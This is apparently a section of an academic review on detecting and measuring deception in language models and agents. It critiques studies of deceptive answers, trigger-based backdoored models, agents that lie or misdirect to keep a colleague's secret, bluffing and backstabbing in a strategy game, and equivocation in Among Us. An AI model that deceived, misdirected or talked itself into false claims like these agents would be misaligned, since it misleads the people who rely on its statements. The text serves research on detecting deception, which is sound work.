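The neutral answers in MASK give a belief as yes, no or a number, with no indication of how confident the model is. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked models for two ratings of each answer they gave. The first, reported belief $b$, is how likely the answer is to be correct. The second, commitment $c$, is how firmly the model could defend the answer if someone challenged it. Both run from 0.05 to 0.95, and the gap between them is

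$$\Gamma=c-b$$

This resembles Marsili's comparison of the confidence a speaker expresses with the confidence she has. But a good debater can defend a claim she doesn't believe, so expressing more confidence than she has is not insincere in itself. It becomes a problem when the hearer sees only the confident defence.

The table shows averages for Qwen3-32B when Asad and colleagues told it to answer MASK questions falsely. The averages include only answers that a separate monitor model labeled deceptive after reading Qwen's reasoning.

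| Instruction | Commitment | Reported belief | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the false answer plainly | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Make the false answer seem honest | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Also claim the highest confidence possible | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

A model's reported belief in its deceptive answers stayed near the bottom of the scale even when it had been instructed to sound confident. When Asad and colleagues showed the model its answer again in a fresh conversation, without the original instructions, it usually rated a deceptive answer as unlikely to be true. People who compared two deceptive answers to the same question said they would be more likely to follow the one with the higher commitment in 78% of comparisons.

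We would expect a model to give a low rating to an answer it gave falsely on request, so a better test is whether reported belief also falls when nobody has asked for a falsehood. Asad and colleagues used 334 of MASK's items and 300 scenarios from another benchmark, and asked either for an answer or for a persuasive correct one. Some answers were deceptive anyway. If we pick one deceptive and one other answer from Qwen at random, the deceptive one will have the lower reported belief about 88% of the time in the other benchmark and 86% in MASK, compared with 50% for guessing. For a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the figures are about 72% and 83%. Commitment distinguished Qwen's deceptive answers less well, at 73% and 72%.

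This comparison is easier than the buyer's problem, where the statement is already known to be false, because the other answers here include correct ones. A system that gave low ratings to all its errors would do well in the comparison even if it couldn't tell its lies from its honest mistakes. To solve the buyer's problem, researchers would need to compare deceptive answers with false but sincere ones.

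Asad and colleagues tested one kind of false answer that might be sincere. Other researchers had trained models to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. The models in the comparison were right at least 90% of the time without the trigger. When it was present, two of them gave false answers, and their reported beliefs in those answers averaged 0.84 and 0.87. Asad and colleagues say these models behave as though they believe the false answer.

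MASK's method would lead to the opposite conclusion if researchers treated the trigger as the pressure, because the answer without the trigger would count as the model's belief and the answer with it as a lie. The ratings suggest that the trigger changes what the model believes, though training may only have taught the model to vouch for false answers as well as give them. Asking for a third rating wouldn't show which explanation is right. It might help to give the model a task that depends on the answer, with the trigger still present, and see which answer it acts on. This would use behaviour to test belief in the causal sense.

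### Agents that keep a secret

Working agents offer more evidence than chatbots because they read documents, make plans and take actions. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) puts agents in a situation where telling the truth would reveal a secret. In a simulated company that uses Slack, an office messaging service, four employees have each asked a personal agent to settle who does which of two tasks.

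Two tasks each need a data scientist, one to work with Bob and the other with Dan. The data scientists, Alice and Carol, have each told a friend in confidence that they won't work with Bob because of his harassment and sexist comments. Their agents can read these messages and have instructions not to reveal private matters, but nobody has told them to deceive anyone. Dan's agent keeps asking anyone who refuses a task what the actual obstacle is. An agent trying to keep its employee away from Bob can give a false or misleading reason, reveal the real one, refuse to explain, or give up and take the task with Bob.

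The private messages also show that Alice and Carol are both much better prepared for the task with Bob. An agent that says Alice is especially well suited to the other task therefore contradicts its own information, and Taraz and colleagues call this a false claim. There were ten runs per model, each with one agent for Alice and one for Carol.

| Model | Agents | Agents that made a false claim |
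|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models together | 140 | 41 (29%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20 | 2 (10%) |

The last two rows differ by only two agents. The two agents in a run also respond to each other, so each model had fewer than 20 independent trials. Taraz and colleagues do not claim that the rates would be the same in other situations.

Misdirection, where an agent says something true in place of its real reason, was more common than false claims. Of the 135 open-weight agents that tried to avoid Bob, 66 misdirected without making a false claim and 28 did neither. Opus 5 misdirected in 11 of 20 cases. A test like MASK that detects only explicit falsehoods would have missed most of the misdirection.

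### Agents that talk themselves into it

The open-weight models' written reasoning shows that 20 of the 41 agents that made false claims noted beforehand that the claim was false. The other 21 had read the fact that contradicted their claim but didn't mention it in their reasoning. A person can read a message, forget it and make an honest mistake, so in those 21 cases, the conflict between the claim and what the agent had read is weaker evidence of a lie.

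The 20 that noticed look like plain liars, but 18 of them then argued themselves out of the doubt, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true. Carol's agent reasoned that calling her "strong" for the task would contradict the evidence, and later decided that it was not a lie. If a lie depends on what the speaker believes at the moment of speaking, as in van Ditmarsch's logic, those 12 agents may not have lied. That seems too generous, since they had seen the evidence and explained it away because the conclusion suited them, much like the dealer who never checks on a mechanic. They would fail a standard based on the information available to the speaker, and they would also break a rule against negligent falsehoods.

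About half of the agents that misdirected also argued away their doubts, and they often described their wording as honest because they had invented nothing. Each statement was true. But suppose Dan's agent asks why Alice doesn't want the task with Bob, and her agent replies that the other task would be a chance to learn. As with the shopper who said "five times", the question affects what the answer means, so Alice's agent has falsely given learning as her reason.

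Telling agents to be honest didn't help. In a version with stricter confidentiality, Taraz and colleagues added an instruction never to lie on Alice's behalf. The number of agents making false claims went from 28 to 30 out of 100, and the number doing so without acknowledging it rose from 9 to 16. The instruction may have led some agents not to consider whether a claim was true, though these numbers are small.

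The duty to keep secrets had a clearer effect. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71% of the open-weight agents revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob, and 38% were non-deceptive, meaning they neither made false claims nor misdirected. With the usual instruction, these shares fell to 29% and 20%. With the strongest instruction, only 1% revealed the secret, while the non-deceptive share stayed at about a fifth.

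In a second experiment, Alice's agent had a ready-made excuse. George, a colleague, invites Alice to a meeting at 4pm, and Bob then proposes the same time for the first meeting of their task. Her agent can accept George's invitation and tell Bob she is busy. GPT-5.6 Sol used this excuse in 8 of 10 runs, although 11 of its 20 agents in the main experiment had made no deceptive statement. In a control version where Alice has no wish to avoid Bob, her agent usually asked George to move his meeting, so the model evidently didn't regard 4pm as fixed. Comparing the two versions doesn't require access to the model's reasoning, which is useful because Anthropic and OpenAI don't reveal the full reasoning of their closed models. The comparison resembles the causal test for intention, except that it removes the agent's motive instead of guaranteeing the result the agent wants.

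### Declared plans and changes of mind

When Alice's agent misdescribes her skills, its statement is about an existing fact. A statement about what the speaker will do is harder to check. "I will attack Bob's fort tomorrow" is a lie if the speaker doesn't intend to attack when she says it, but she may change her mind by tomorrow.

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, studied statements of this kind in a game. Twenty agents, all running on GPT-5-mini, build up industry and military forces, attack their neighbours, and use up a shared environment. If it runs out, they all lose. In some versions of the game, each agent tells its neighbours which of them, if any, it will attack next turn. The researchers compare this announcement with what the agent does.

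| Announcement | Next turn | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | No attack | Honest peace |
| Attack on A | Attack on A | Honest threat |
| Attack on A | No attack | Bluff (a lie) |
| Attack on A | Attack on B | Diversion (a lie) |
| No attack | Attack on A | Backstab (a lie) |

By this measure, 44% of announcements were lies when the instructions didn't mention lying, and 65% when they explicitly allowed it. Backstabs made up only about 0.4% to 2% of announcements, so broken promises of peace were rare overall. To find out how reliable such a promise was, one would instead divide the number of backstabs by the number of times agents announced no attack.

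The measure also counts every change of mind as a lie. An attack succeeds only if the attacker has more military blocks than the target. Suppose an agent with five blocks sincerely announces an attack on a neighbour with three. If the neighbour has six by the next turn, the agent sensibly holds back, and the researchers record a bluff. If another player has eliminated the neighbour by then and the agent attacks someone else, the researchers record a diversion. By the Shuar-Achuar standard for commitments, the agent probably wouldn't have lied in either case.

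A language model's output is partly random, so it can announce one plan and later choose another even when nothing new has happened. Before calling such a mismatch a lie, researchers need to know how often sincere plans change. They could have each agent privately record its plan when it announces one. If the private plan differs from the announcement, the agent has probably lied. If the two match and the agent later does something else, it has probably changed its mind.

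Suppose agents made 1,000 announcements and 440 didn't come true. If the private plan matched the announcement in 300 of those 440 cases, the lie rate would be 14%, not 44%. The lie rate could also be higher than 44%, since an agent might lie about its plan and then happen to do what it had said. The published measure would count such an accidental truth as honest.

The effect of allowing lies is better evidence of deception than the 44% figure. Permission to lie shouldn't make circumstances change more often, yet mismatches rose by 21 percentage points. Diversions doubled from 17% to 34% of announcements and account for most of this rise. Some of the increase could still come from sincere agents that took their announcements less seriously once they knew lying was allowed.

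The researchers also wrongly told the agents that green energy could restore the environment, when in the game it could only slow the damage. An agent that repeated this to a neighbour would have made an honest mistake. The lie rates are unaffected, because they cover only announcements about attacks.

### Counting vague answers as deception

In *Among Us*, players on a spaceship have secret roles. Most are crewmates, who do routine jobs, and a few are impostors, who kill crewmates. After somebody finds a body, the players discuss who might be guilty and vote on whom to eject. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-based games in which every player was a copy of Llama 3.2, an older open-weight model. They sorted deceptive speech into three kinds:

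- Falsification is saying something the speaker knows to be false, such as claiming to have been in the medical bay throughout.
- Concealment is leaving out a relevant fact, such as a killing nearby.
- Equivocation is misleading through vague or noncommittal language.

Equivocation made up 91.2% of the total, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. The remaining 6.0% was missing or impossible to interpret. Milkowski and Weninger conclude that the agents favoured ambiguity over outright lies and suggest that training against false statements may have encouraged this.

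Only the first category requires the speaker to disbelieve what she says. The third, equivocation, is hard to identify from words alone. The study's example is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." An impostor could say this to hide a murder, but a crewmate who had passed the storage room and seen nothing could say it sincerely. Equivocation is the most common category for both crewmates and impostors. Since crewmates have no guilty secret, some of what the study counts as deception may just be vagueness.

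The study's other results add to this doubt. In a separate analysis, about 98% of utterances were directives, such as proposals to check a certain room, which usually assert very little. Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger take as a sign that agents become evasive under suspicion. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, so agents do more talking of every kind.

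Gemini, an AI system, classified the utterances. On a sample of 50, its labels agreed with human ones 86% of the time, while the two human coders agreed with each other 73% of the time. This shows that Gemini read the sentences much as people did, but neither Gemini nor people can tell from a vague sentence what an impostor knew. The game's records show which room each agent was in and who else was there, so researchers could compare each vague answer with what that agent had seen, as Taraz and colleagues compared claims with the messages an agent had read. "I didn't really see what happened" would then count as a lie from the killer and as a sincere answer from a crewmate who saw nothing.
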